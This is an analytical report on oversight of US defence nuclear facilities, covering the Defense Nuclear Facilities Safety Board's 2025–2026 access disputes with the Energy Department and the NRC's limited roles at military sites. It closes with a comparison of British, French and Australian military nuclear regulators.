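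The department had promised the order by 27 December 2024, along with a standard on how officials review and approve safety-basis documents. A revised standard for sorting facilities by hazard was due in June 2025. In May 2025 the department wrote that it could not estimate a date for any of the three until it better understood the effects of its internal changes. In an August letter, the Board's acting chairman, Thomas Summers, acknowledged that reorganisation might explain the delay and asked for a briefing within 30 days. The department did not reply to the request.

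Other parts of the plan could not start until these three items were finished. Patricia Lee, by then the Board's only member, pointed out to Congress that the department could have proposed a revised plan but had not. In July 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline for the order, the department still had not delivered. It had accepted a legal duty to carry out the plan, but the Board cannot penalize it for missing a deadline.

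Recommendation 2019-1, on hazards at the Pantex Plant in Texas, went much better. Workers at Pantex assemble, refurbish and take apart nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs weapons work, replaced ceilings in buildings where falling debris might have struck a nuclear explosive and set it off. It also added controls to prevent accidental detonation of the high explosive in several types of weapon. The Board closed the recommendation in January 2025 but listed some remaining problems with the B61 bomb.

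Recommendation 2019-2 addressed the risk to workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina from an accidental release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. After the Secretary rejected it, the Board used a weaker tool. In October 2023 it requested an annual report and briefing on the department's own safety improvements at the site. The department missed the one due in April 2026.

The account of the Pantex repairs comes from DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), a document written to persuade Congress to fund the Board. NNSA might have replaced the ceilings eventually without the recommendation. But the same document describes a smaller case in which the Board's contribution is easier to trace. Board staff noticed cast-iron fittings, which tend to fail in earthquakes, in new fire-suppression systems at Pantex. The Board wrote to the department in April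 2024, and the department circulated a warning to all its sites the following January. Board staff then reviewed the specifications of other projects and asked NNSA about those that did not forbid the fittings. NNSA found them in the design for a plutonium plant at Savannah River, and the contractors removed them from the design before any were installed.

Although nobody issued a formal recommendation in that case, the change depended on engineers who could read the plans of an unfinished building and ask about a detail while it was still cheap to change.

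### The first fight over access

Until May 2018, the department's staff dealt with the Board under a manual whose first version the two agencies had written together in 1996. The department then replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the Board's collaboration because it regarded the order as an internal document. At a Board hearing that August, Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette argued that the manual was outdated and had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and outside advisers such as the Board.

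The Board's chairman protested in September that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish the Board's ability" to do its job under the statute. He objected that the order removed on-site workers from the Board's remit and limited timely access to people, places and information. The Secretary replied in December that the order did not hinder cooperation.

Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, when the annual defence authorisation act wrote workers' safety into the Board's mission and clarified when the Secretary may deny access. The act also barred the Board from publishing information that other laws protect, "including deliberative process information", meaning officials' internal drafts and advice. The Board reads this as confirmation that it may see such material, since Congress would otherwise have no need to bar it from publishing it. The department issued a revised order, Order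 140.1A, in June 2020.

That October, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the 2018 order had conflicted with the statute even before Congress amended it. The order restricted access in ways the unamended statute did not, and it departed from long-standing practice about which NNSA meetings the Board's staff could attend at Pantex.

GAO also found that the revised order had not settled the matter. Board officials feared that the department might interpret the Secretary's power to deny access too broadly and withhold information the Board had always received. On GAO's advice and at Congress's direction, the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement a few months later. GAO had also urged the department to train its staff more thoroughly in dealing with the Board, but the department did not agree.

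### From no denials to eight

Summers (2025) told Congress in July that the Board had no denials of access to report for the first half of the year. Lee (2026) reported in January that the Secretary had still not formally denied access, but described long delays, one of which had already decided the outcome of a safety review.

The review concerned the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation in Nevada, where scientists will run experiments that use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA's leaders were considering whether to exempt the laboratory from the department's requirements on automatic fire suppression, protecting people in a fire, and underground facilities. NNSA's own experts had compared the alternatives and concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to get a meeting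 on the matter but never got one, and in the meantime NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption. The lack of a meeting does not count as a denial, because nobody refused the request.

The July 2025 figure of zero also needs care, because it counts only written requests that the Secretary denies. A year later the Board disclosed that its staff had regularly received NNSA's schedules of subcritical experiments until February 2025, which falls within the period for which Summers reported no denials. If the department stops sending a document, the count doesn't change unless the Secretary denies a written request for it.

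In its report of 10 July 2026, DNFSB (2026) described the most significant access problems in its history, including these eight explicit denials.

| What the Board's staff asked for | NNSA's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety and operations call with its sites | Refused, because the call was for NNSA staff and contractors only; supplied the written slides |
| Reports by two senior managers at the Nevada site, and notices of facilities starting up | Stopped sending them in January; resumed after a new request, with information on other facilities blacked out |
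| The schedule for safety-basis work in Nevada | Withdrew it; supplied a copy with similar redactions |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee | Withdrew them as "deliberative or pre-decisional" |
| To observe planning meetings on infrastructure, as staff had for a decade | Refused, because the meetings were pre-decisional and largely about facilities outside the Board's remit |
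| The technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex | Refused, because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| To observe meetings of the council that plans subcritical experiments | Refused after an "internal review", with no further reason |
| The council's schedules | Refused, because the contents went beyond the Board's mission |

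Most of the eight requests were for access to meetings, schedules and routine reports, and none was for entry to a nuclear facility. Engineers use these sources to learn what a site is about to do and decide where to look. Without them, an inspector can still walk around a plant but is more likely to arrive after the important choices have been made. Several requests were for access that the department had granted for years and then withdrawn, sometimes without telling the Board.

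The Board also listed what it called "constructive" denials, requests that the department had neither granted nor refused long after a response was due. One stopped a review at Pantex, where workers use electrical testers on nuclear explosives and on some of the components that keep the weapons safe. Stray electrical energy from a tester could be very dangerous. The Board's staff asked for 33 documents from NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia National Laboratories, and held two sessions with the people involved. On 11 March NNSA suspended its help while it considered whether the review fell within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not answered by July.

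Other unanswered requests concerned rules the department was rewriting. The Board had asked for draft changes to the regulation that protects workers from radiation, and for a memorandum on dropping the principle that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. It had also asked for a list of regulations that the department might allow to expire. The department never sent the list. In May 2026 it issued a final rule adding expiry provisions to several of its regulations, which made the request pointless, as had happened with the fire exemption.

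### The Energy Department's case

The Secretary did not answer the Board's letter of 29 April 2026, which asked him to confirm or reverse the denials made up to then. The department did not immediately respond when the trade publication ExchangeMonitor sought comment for *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). The department's fullest argument is in a memorandum that two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent to its site managers on 10 March. The Board attached the memorandum to its April letter (DNFSB, 2026).

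McConnell and Sosson accept that the department must cooperate with whatever the statute authorises. They stress that the Board advises and does not regulate, and that the President and the Secretary have their own duties to protect safety and security at the sites and a privilege to keep internal advice confidential. They write that some site managers had complained that the Board's staff were asking for more than the law allows. They therefore told managers to withhold draft rules and other deliberative material because, in their view, the Board may review only standards already in force. They added that the Board has no authority over non-nuclear or non-defence facilities, and that its functions generally do not extend to the safety of nuclear weapons.

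Anyone who doubts whether a request is within the Board's authority must withhold the information, tell the Board that the department is reviewing the request, and refer the request to headquarters and the lawyers. The memorandum overrides the department's existing orders on the subject until officials can rewrite them.

The Board's reply on nuclear weapons is convincing. The memorandum cites the sentence in the statute that excludes weapon safety from the Board's functions, but omits the next one, which entitles the Board to any weapons information its work requires. The department's position on drafts is also weak. Congress rejected the same position in 2019, and GAO found that even the earlier statute had not barred the Board from seeing deliberative material. According to the Board, the department acknowledged the right in Order 140.1A, which was still in force. Advice on a safety rule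 is also much less useful once the rule is final.

The dispute over jurisdiction is harder. The Board argues that the statute lets it judge what access is necessary. But the access has to serve the Board's "responsibilities", which Congress defined, so the department can fairly reply that an agency should not be the sole judge of its own remit. The electrical testers illustrate the problem because they bear on both the safety of the plant and the weapon itself. Neither the Board's letter nor the memorandum cites a court ruling on who decides such a case. The Board's lawyer wrote to the department's lawyers in March asking for a meeting, and six weeks later had received no reply.

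Even if the department is right about some of the limits, the memorandum lets it keep disputed information until its own officials are satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with "prompt" access. Under the older practice, the Board's staff usually received the information, and the Board took the occasional refusal to the Secretary.

### A board with one member

Vacancies weakened the Board's ability to press its case. It needs three members for a quorum, and in January 2025 it fell to two. This was its second loss of a quorum ever, and both came within two years, according to GAO (2025). Summers left on 18 October when his term ended, leaving only Lee. The 2019 act that strengthened the Board's right of access also barred members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms, so seats now become vacant sooner when no successor has been appointed.

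The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a network of campaign groups, noted in a September letter that a temporary provision gave the smaller Board a statutory quorum for one year. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, reported the next month that without new members the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026. After that, according to an assessment the newspaper quoted, it could offer "only nonbinding advice". The phrase is a little misleading, because the Secretary could always reject the Board's recommendations. The Board lost the ability to make him respond to a recommendation in public.

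The staff still carry out inspections and review designs, and Lee, the only remaining member, can write to the Secretary and report denials to Congress. Before leaving, Summers delegated some of his powers, including the power to issue reporting requirements while the Board had no quorum, according to a letter from DNFSB (2025). Lee issued two such requirements in letters of March and April 2026, and the department had met neither by July. Some career officials in the department have said that certain requests got no response because the Board lacks a quorum. The Board answers that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has.

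The Board has also stopped publishing most of its routine findings for now. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, a notice beside the July report on the Board's website said it was not posting its inspectors' weekly reports, monthly site reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department to review them for sensitive information. Such a review can be legitimate at a weapons site, but these reports let workers and nearby residents follow the Board's findings from week to week, and the department's part in the review now affects what they can read.

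Lack of money does not explain the Board's decline. The President's request for fiscal year 2027, which Congress still has to approve, is $45.0 million and the equivalent of 120 full-time staff. That matches the 2026 request and is slightly more than the $42.6 million and 112 staff of 2025. About 70 per cent of the money would go on salaries and benefits, and two-thirds of the staff would work in the technical office. The Board would keep resident inspectors at five sites. It covers about 100 facilities, so it would cost about $450,000 a year per facility, a rough guide to the price of a standing expert inspectorate.

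The situation had not visibly improved by November 2026. In *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), which announced an expert briefing on the 12th, the Arms Control Association wrote that the department was still denying requests and that the White House had failed to nominate enough members. The association, which campaigns for arms control and openly criticizes the department, also wrote that the purpose of the department's Project Velocity "appears to be" to weaken safety rules for weapons production. Eleven days later, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

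### Did the law secure access, or the department's consent?

This model seems to have worked for a long time. Even in its most critical report, the Board told Congress that the department and its contractors had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades, and that the Board and the Secretary had worked directly to resolve the rare exceptions. The Board had some reason to overstate past cooperation, since doing so would make the present look worse, but GAO's 2020 review also found that the department had departed from long-standing practices of access. The ceilings at Pantex and the fittings at Savannah River suggest that engineers without licensing power can get physical changes made inside secret plants.

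It is much less clear how much safer the Board made the sites overall. The Board was not always effective even when it had access. Two outside assessments in 2018 described a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among the members, which damaged morale and the staff's confidence in them. By 2025 the Board had dealt with 36 of the 41 management recommendations from GAO and other reviewers, so its internal problems had largely eased before the worst of the access dispute.

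The main evidence that access depended on consent is a comparison of July 2025 with July 2026. The number of explicit denials rose from none to eight, although the statute, the memorandum of understanding and the Energy Secretary were the same on both dates. The legal right was evidently not enough to keep the information coming. The department had become less willing to share information while it was raising weapons production and rewriting its safety rules. The Board had also lost its second member and its quorum, and the public record doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to the denials.

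The department tried to narrow the Board's access in 2018 and largely failed, which consent alone does not explain. After public hearings, a GAO review and an amended statute, it rewrote its order and signed the memorandum. The Board still had its quorum then, and Congress was willing to legislate on its behalf. The right of access seems to have held while someone with power over the department was prepared to enforce it. In 2026 the Board could not issue a formal recommendation, and filling its seats was up to the President, who is also the Energy Secretary's superior.

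Congress could step in again, but last time the amendment came nineteen months after the department's order, and a site can make many decisions in that time. NNSA's leaders approved the fire exemption in Nevada while the Board's staff were still trying to get a meeting about it.

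## The US nuclear regulator at military sites it does not license

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the licensing power it withheld from the Board, and nobody may run a commercial power reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. Weapons plants and military reactors are mostly exempt, but NRC staff still work on some of them under various statutes, agreements and invitations. At some sites they only read reports, while at others they must tell Congress if they think the Energy Department is breaching a safety standard.

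### Where the licence stops

The exemptions are in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 91(b) lets the President authorise the Pentagon to make or acquire nuclear weapons and military reactors. Under section 110 (42 USC 2140), neither the Pentagon nor its contractors need a licence for these reactors. The same section exempts facilities built or run "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". This was the Atomic Energy Commission, which made bombs and promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave licensing to the NRC. The weapons plants and laboratories eventually passed to the Energy Department and kept their exemption.

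The 1974 act also made exceptions. The Energy Department needs an NRC licence for a demonstration reactor that supplies a power grid or is meant to show that a design suits commercial use. It also needs one for certain stores of high-level radioactive waste, including those built for long-term storage of its own waste. In 1998 Congress extended the requirement to a planned plant at Savannah River that would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. The NRC authorised construction in 2005, but the department cancelled the project in 2018, before the plant had run. A civilian regulator can therefore license a building on a weapons site if Congress requires it.

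### Contaminated military land

Old military sites can hold radioactive material, such as the radium once used to make aircraft dials glow. The Atomic Energy Act requires even government agencies to have a licence for much of this material. The Pentagon argues that it does not need a licence where it is cleaning up the material, because the Superfund law on hazardous sites exempts this work from permits. The NRC holds that the law exempts only the clean-up work done on the site, and that the Pentagon still needs a licence to possess the material.

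The 2016 *Memorandum of Understanding* between the NRC and the Pentagon records both positions in this disagreement without resolving it. While the agreement lasts, the NRC monitors sites instead of licensing them. If a site already has a licence, the Pentagon can ask the NRC to suspend it during the clean-up.

Each year the Pentagon sends the NRC an inventory of the sites where it is dealing with a confirmed release of radioactive material. The NRC then has 60 days to choose its role at each site that interests it. Where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already supervises the work, the NRC can "stay informed" and receive plans, finished reports and other regulators' comments. If it "monitors" a site, it also sees drafts while there is time to change them, and its staff can observe the work and take their own samples. The Pentagon has agreed to help arrange visits and sampling in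 both cases.

When the Pentagon releases land for unrestricted use, the remaining radioactive material must expose people to no more than 25 millirem of radiation a year, less than a tenth of the average American's dose from natural sources. The NRC uses this limit in its monitoring. It publishes its monitoring reports and its correspondence with the Pentagon, so a state agency with its own instruments can check either side's figures.

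If the two agencies disagree, they exchange written positions at successively higher levels, up to the officials who signed the memorandum. If that fails, the NRC must notify the EPA, the state and "potential future owners of the property". This puts pressure on the Pentagon, which often wants to hand over closed bases, because a buyer who has read the notice may back out of the purchase. The NRC also reserves whatever power it has to take regulatory action, and using that power would reopen the argument about licences. An agency that never had a claim to license the work would lack this second source of pressure.

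The NRC's right to information is limited. The Pentagon promises only "reasonable efforts" to supply additional data within 60 days of a request, and either agency can leave the memorandum on 30 days' notice, so the Pentagon could withdraw before its answer was due. The NRC also can't release classified information without written permission from the agency responsible for it.

When the NRC only stays informed about a site, its oversight depends on the quality of the supervision it relies on. At the former Hunters Point naval shipyard in San Francisco, the NRC had already chosen to rely on the EPA when a contractor's employees falsified soil samples. The NRC could still act against the contractor, Tetra Tech EC, because the company held its own NRC licence, and in 2016 the NRC proposed a $7,000 fine. The memorandum preserves this means of enforcement by having the Pentagon check whether its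 contractors need licences, even where the Pentagon itself does not have one.

### A duty to monitor defence waste

Congress created a firmer role for the NRC in the disposal of waste from making weapons material. Reprocessing spent fuel left tanks of liquid that the law normally treats as high-level waste, which must go to a deep repository. The NRC had already been involved with the tanks at Savannah River and at Hanford, in Washington state, in the 1990s. The Energy Department wanted to leave some of the less radioactive residue in place, mixed into a cement-like grout. In 2003 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the department could not exempt the waste from the repository requirement on its own authority.

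Section 3116 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2005 lets the Energy Department classify some waste in South Carolina and Idaho as not high-level, but it does not cover Hanford, which has the largest stock. The Energy Secretary must consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before deciding on a batch of waste. The department must remove the most radioactive elements as far as is practical, and the disposal must meet the NRC's performance objectives for low-level waste. NRC staff examine the technical case and give their view, but the Secretary decides.

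The statute then requires the NRC to monitor the disposal in coordination with the state. If the NRC considers that the department is failing to meet the objectives, it must inform the department, the state and several congressional committees as soon as practicable. A court can review the Secretary's decision and any failure by the NRC to monitor. That last provision protects against an overseer that is reluctant to raise problems, and the 2016 memorandum has no equivalent.

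In 2012 NRC staff wrote that they no longer had reasonable assurance that the grout vaults at Savannah River would keep future radiation doses within the limit. The Department of Energy replied with further analysis, and disposal continued. The NRC could not have ordered a halt, but under section 3116 its findings go to South Carolina, which had issued a permit for the vaults and could enforce the permit's conditions.

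### Naval reactors, on request

The NRC has no comparable duty for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. A single office, Naval Reactors, designs them and is responsible for their safety. Its director is an admiral who serves both the Navy and the Energy Department. President Reagan set out this arrangement in a 1982 executive order, and Congress later made it permanent.

Naval Reactors has nonetheless asked the NRC for technical reviews of its reactor designs. NRC staff with clearances and members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, study the classified safety case and advise Naval Reactors, which decides how to respond. Section 3116's duty to report to Congress does not apply, and the detailed reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the advice has changed a design.

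The practice shows that civilian engineers can review a secret military design in detail without taking control of it. Its weakness is that Naval Reactors chooses whether to ask for a review, so a programme that is in a hurry or has something to hide can go without one.

### The trial of the late 1990s

In these roles, the Energy Department or the military remains responsible for its own safety. In the 1990s, the government briefly tested external regulation of the Energy Department's nuclear activities, which an advisory committee and an internal working group had both recommended. NRC Chairman Shirley Jackson and Energy Secretary Federico Peña agreed to the trial in June 1997, as Jackson recalled at an NRC briefing two years later.

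In "simulated regulation", NRC staff compared each facility with the standards they would apply as its regulator, but they could not enforce them. The NRC planned six to ten of these tests over two years (NRC 1997). The agencies completed three, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a basin for storing spent fuel at Savannah River.

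In July 1999, the NRC reported that the three facilities would need few if any changes to their equipment, safety programmes or procedures to come under NRC oversight (NRC 1999). Its task force concluded that the NRC could be the sole outside regulator of radiation safety there if it had enough money and staff. The task force also thought that NRC regulation would make the department more credible, because the public can follow and take part in the NRC's proceedings.

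The task force believed that the department's estimates of the transition's cost were higher than the evidence justified. The department had once strongly endorsed external regulation, but it had become less certain even before the trial began. Bill Richardson, who succeeded Peña, decided against seeking the necessary legislation, and Congress did not act on its own. The department believed that the gains would not justify the expense.

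The favourable result was also limited in scope. The trial excluded all defence programmes, so it provides little evidence of how the NRC would have coped with a plant that assembles warheads. Congress had considered defence sites separately, asking the safety board what its own role should be if they came under outside regulation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) addressed this in a report that November. The trial also covered only three facilities in a very large complex, and the department had helped to choose them.

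Even so, a trial like this is an easy way to find out what regulation would involve. The NRC did not need new powers to run it, and it replaced a general argument about burdens with a list of the changes that particular buildings would need. However, the NRC was probably not a neutral judge of whether its own job should grow, and the department had an equally obvious interest in preventing that.

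### Watching another agency's review

The government has since moved in the other direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department and the Pentagon to get new reactors running quickly under their own authority. The Energy Department initially chose 11 projects and aimed to have at least three reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The Army started the Janus programme to put small reactors on military bases. In August 2026 it awarded five vendors up to $2.2 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

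The Energy Department's reactors avoid NRC licensing because of their stated purpose. Trump's order describes them as tests of basic technological viability rather than demonstrations of commercial suitability, which would need a licence under the 1974 act. Many of the companies hope to sell their designs commercially, though, and will then have to apply to the NRC for a licence.

Groom (2025), then acting head of the NRC office that licenses reactors, told staff how to deal with these companies in the meantime. His guidance of 11 December, *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants*, lets staff observe parts of the two departments' reviews, where they have "no regulatory authority". A company that wants observers writes to the NRC, naming the stages they should attend and the feedback it wants. The NRC bills the company for the staff's time.

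The company also controls most of the information. The departments' contracts prevent them from giving the company's documents to the NRC without the company's approval, so Groom advises the company to supply them directly. The project manager and the lead technical reviewer usually attend. They may ask questions to understand the design, and they note any problems that could later make a civilian licence harder to get.

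It is less clear what staff should do if they see a danger that nobody has asked about. Groom encourages them to tell the departments whether they think a design is adequate. But he also tells them to limit themselves to questions, to keep their observations within the scope of the feedback requested, and to share that feedback with the departments "at the agencies' request". A cautious engineer could read this as advice not to raise a danger until asked.

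An adverse NRC comment does not bind either department, and the reactor can still start up. The company may take it seriously anyway, because the same NRC staff could later review its application for a commercial licence. A company that intends to sell only to the military lacks that incentive and has little reason to invite the NRC at all. CAISI's agreements with AI developers are also voluntary, and a developer that sells only to the military has similarly little reason to sign one.

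Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel, took a more favourable view in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026). She thought the guidance emphasised that the NRC's licensing process was "not being displaced", and she welcomed the transparency about how the agencies were working together.

The NRC can also lend staff to the Energy Department to support its safety reviews, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. It does this under interagency agreements, in which one agency does work for another. By April 2026, 12 NRC employees were embedded with the department and its reactor projects, according to an NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). Lent engineers can do more than observers because they take part in the review itself, but they can hardly serve as an outside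 check because they are working for the agency that approves the reactor.

### When the civilian regulator relies on the military's review

Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 calls for a faster route to a civilian licence for reactor designs that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy has tested and shown to work safely. Under the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should review only the risks that arise from the new civilian use, not those the departments have already addressed. The NRC proposed a rule to carry this out on 2 April 2026 (NRC, 2026).

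Under the rule, an applicant with a novel design has to demonstrate that its safety features work, typically through analysis, tests, operating experience or a prototype. The existing regulation gives two options for doing this, and the proposal would have added a third, which was to cite the design's successful testing and its authorisation by a department. The applicant would have had to explain how the earlier approval met the NRC's requirements and address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions. In return, the NRC expected not to repeat technical reviews of the same issues.

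The NRC released the final rule on 22 October 2026, but its starting date is less certain. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, which the NRC expected the following week. However, in a 23 November notice covered by Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the NRC still described the rule as being published separately. That notice put into effect a voluntary guide to help companies match the departments' requirements with the NRC's. The draft guide had drawn 56 comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

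The proposed rule had drawn 136 comments. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the ordinary licensing route slow and expensive. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents feared reliance on military data, some of it possibly classified, could bypass independent civilian oversight. They also pointed out that the Energy and Defense departments may tolerate different risks and use different containment rules.

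The NRC changed the text in response. A separate subsection of the final version allows an applicant to use information from a prior authorisation to show that a design meets the existing requirement. The NRC stated that nothing in the rule delegates its functions or lets it "forego an independent review". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had already promised that the agency would "make and own its decisions".

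The NRC has a reasonable case for relying on the departments' work. Testing a reactor yields measurements that no paper study can supply, and making a company repeat a sound experiment would waste money without improving safety. Jeremy Bowen, who runs the NRC's new Office of Advanced Reactors, said in an NRC release that the agency would "build on that work, not repeat it".

The NRC will have difficulty knowing whether the work was sound. The Energy Department was reviewing reactor designs while trying to meet a presidential deadline for starting up the reactors. NRC employees who watched or helped with that review should understand its weaknesses, but those who helped may find it awkward to criticise. If some of the test data is classified, NRC staff with clearances can read it, but a state government or a local resident challenging the licence may not be able to.

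The NRC is also losing the people who would catch a bad review. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. The NRC can still legally reject whatever the departments send it, but an overstretched reviewer will be tempted to accept a finished analysis from another agency.

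The table sets out what NRC staff may do in each of these roles, and what happens if they find a problem.

| Role | Legal basis | What NRC staff may do | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| License an Energy Department facility | Exceptions in the 1974 act and later statutes | Review, inspect and set conditions | The NRC can refuse, suspend or withdraw the licence |
| Stay informed at a clean-up site | 2016 memorandum with the Pentagon | Read plans and finished reports; visit and take samples | Talks up to the signatories, then a warning to the EPA, the state and future owners |
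| Monitor a clean-up site | Same memorandum | Also comment on drafts and observe the work | The same steps, with a public monitoring report |
| Consult on and monitor defence waste | Section 3116 | Advise before the Secretary decides; monitor disposal with the state | A mandatory report to the department, the state and Congress; the state can enforce its permit |
| Review a naval reactor design | Request from Naval Reactors | Study the classified safety case and advise | Naval Reactors decides what to do |
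| Simulate regulation | 1997 agreement with the Energy Department | Compare a facility with NRC standards | A report, with no enforcement |
| Observe a department's reactor review | December 2025 guidance and the company's request | Ask questions and comment | The reactor can still start, but the company may face trouble over a later civilian licence |
| Work on loan to the Energy Department | Interagency agreement | Help with the department's own safety review | The department decides |
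| Use a department's review in civilian licensing | Final rule of October 2026 | Accept earlier evidence, or ask for more | The NRC can refuse the civilian licence, but the department's own reactor can keep running |

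## Military nuclear regulators in Britain, France and Australia

Britain, France and Australia have permanent regulators for military nuclear work, whereas the NRC's roles at American military sites developed case by case. Britain's civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the companies that run weapons and submarine sites, and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), a unit of the Ministry of Defence, covers activities that the law exempts. France has a separate defence nuclear safety authority for its secret installations. Australia's new naval regulator has full licensing power but answers to the defence minister.

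| Regulator | Who appoints its head or board | Reports to | May enter | Can it stop work? | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR (Britain) | Work and Pensions Secretary appoints the chair | Work and Pensions Secretary | Licensed sites, and ministry-run nuclear sites under safety and radiation law | Yes, at licensed sites | Inspection reports and an annual report |
| DNSR (Britain) | Head of the Defence Safety Authority | Defence Secretary, through that authority | Sites and activities it authorises | Only under ministry policy | Little; the ministry stopped releasing its annual reports in 2017 |
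| Defence nuclear safety authority (France) | Government, by decree | Defence and energy ministers | Secret installations and military nuclear systems | Ministers take the main decisions on its advice | Little; local commissions receive unclassified information |
| Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator (Australia) | Defence minister | Defence minister | Places where licensed work goes on | Yes, by suspending or cancelling a licence | An annual report to Parliament |

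### Britain: a licence that depends on who runs the site

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 does not apply where the Ministry of Defence, as part of the Crown, directly controls the nuclear work. A company that does the work under contract needs a licence, even if the ministry owns the equipment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore licenses the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains British warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, and the plant where Rolls-Royce makes submarine fuel. It does not license the naval base on the Clyde, because the Navy runs it.

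A licence carries 36 standard conditions. ONR can order a shutdown or prosecute the operator, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government created to speed up nuclear projects. ONR has more than 600 staff and recovers about 95 per cent of its costs from the organisations it regulates.

Two exemptions apply even on licensed sites. Under the Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991, licence conditions cannot affect the design of a nuclear weapon. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 also exempts a reactor "comprised in a means of transport", which in practice means a submarine. At Devonport dockyard, the Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses a site where submarines come for repair, but the licence does not cover the reactors inside them.

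DNSR regulates these exempt activities, along with the bases the ministry runs itself. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA02-DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) explains that DNSR's authority comes from a policy statement by the Defence Secretary. The statement commits the ministry to results at least as good as the law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable. DNSR issues authorisations with conditions that closely follow ONR's, and adds others for specifically military work. When engineers bring a new submarine reactor into service, they must pause at set points until DNSR lets them continue.

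DNSR can therefore hold up work, but only because the ministry tells its own staff and contractors to obey. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce notes that DNSR has no direct legal powers. If a commander or programme manager resists, it can make recommendations and raise the problem with more senior people in the ministry. DNSR is separate from the people who run the submarines and build the weapons, but both answer to the Defence Secretary.

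ONR also enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act and the radiation regulations at the naval bases it does not license. The Act covers workplaces in general, including the ministry's, and gives ONR inspectors a right of access to these bases. The Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator, used to do part of this work and handed it over in an agreement published by ONR (2015). ONR cannot prosecute the ministry, because it is a Crown body, but the ministry can be censured through an administrative procedure for conduct that would have led to the prosecution of a company.

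### Two regulators at a warhead factory

At AWE, the civilian regulator, ONR, and the military regulator, DNSR, both have duties in the same buildings. They divide the work under a Letter of Understanding signed in February, which is not legally binding (ONR, 2026). ONR leads on nuclear and radiation hazards at the site, and DNSR regulates the weapon itself throughout its life, including design, assembly and storage.

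If AWE wants to open a new building at Burghfield to assemble warheads, it writes a safety case, a document that identifies the hazards and explains how the company will control them. ONR's inspectors examine the building, its cranes, radiation protection and emergency plans. DNSR examines the assembly process and how the weapon would behave in an accident.

The risk of a crane dropping a component concerns both ONR and DNSR, because the danger depends partly on the weapon's secret design. ONR can ask DNSR for written assurance that the component would survive a fall from the crane's full height. It can then judge the crane without seeing the design. DNSR can ask ONR for assurance in return, for example that the crane would survive an earthquake. Before ONR issues a formal permission under the licence, it must ask for DNSR's views. If ONR still thinks the crane is unsafe, it can withhold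 the permission, and AWE would break the law by doing work that needs it.

ONR's licensing powers stop when workers bring a weapon's explosives close to the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. DNSR is in charge from then on. Under the *General Agreement between Ministry of Defence and Office for Nuclear Regulation*, signed in 2015, ONR's licence conditions applied again once workers had taken the weapon apart and removed the explosives from the assembly building.

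Under that agreement, ONR promised not to challenge a weapon's design or ask for design information irrelevant to radiation safety. In return, the ministry agreed to make sure AWE carefully considered ONR's safety comments, even when they might affect the design. ONR also kept the right "to investigate fully any emergency/incident" at AWE, with no exception for assembled weapons. Disputes over access went up the normal chain of command, so ONR might have to seek help from the superiors of whoever had turned its inspectors away. A new memorandum replaced the agreement in 2024 (ONR 2024), but the 2026 letter keeps the boundary between explosives and fissile material.

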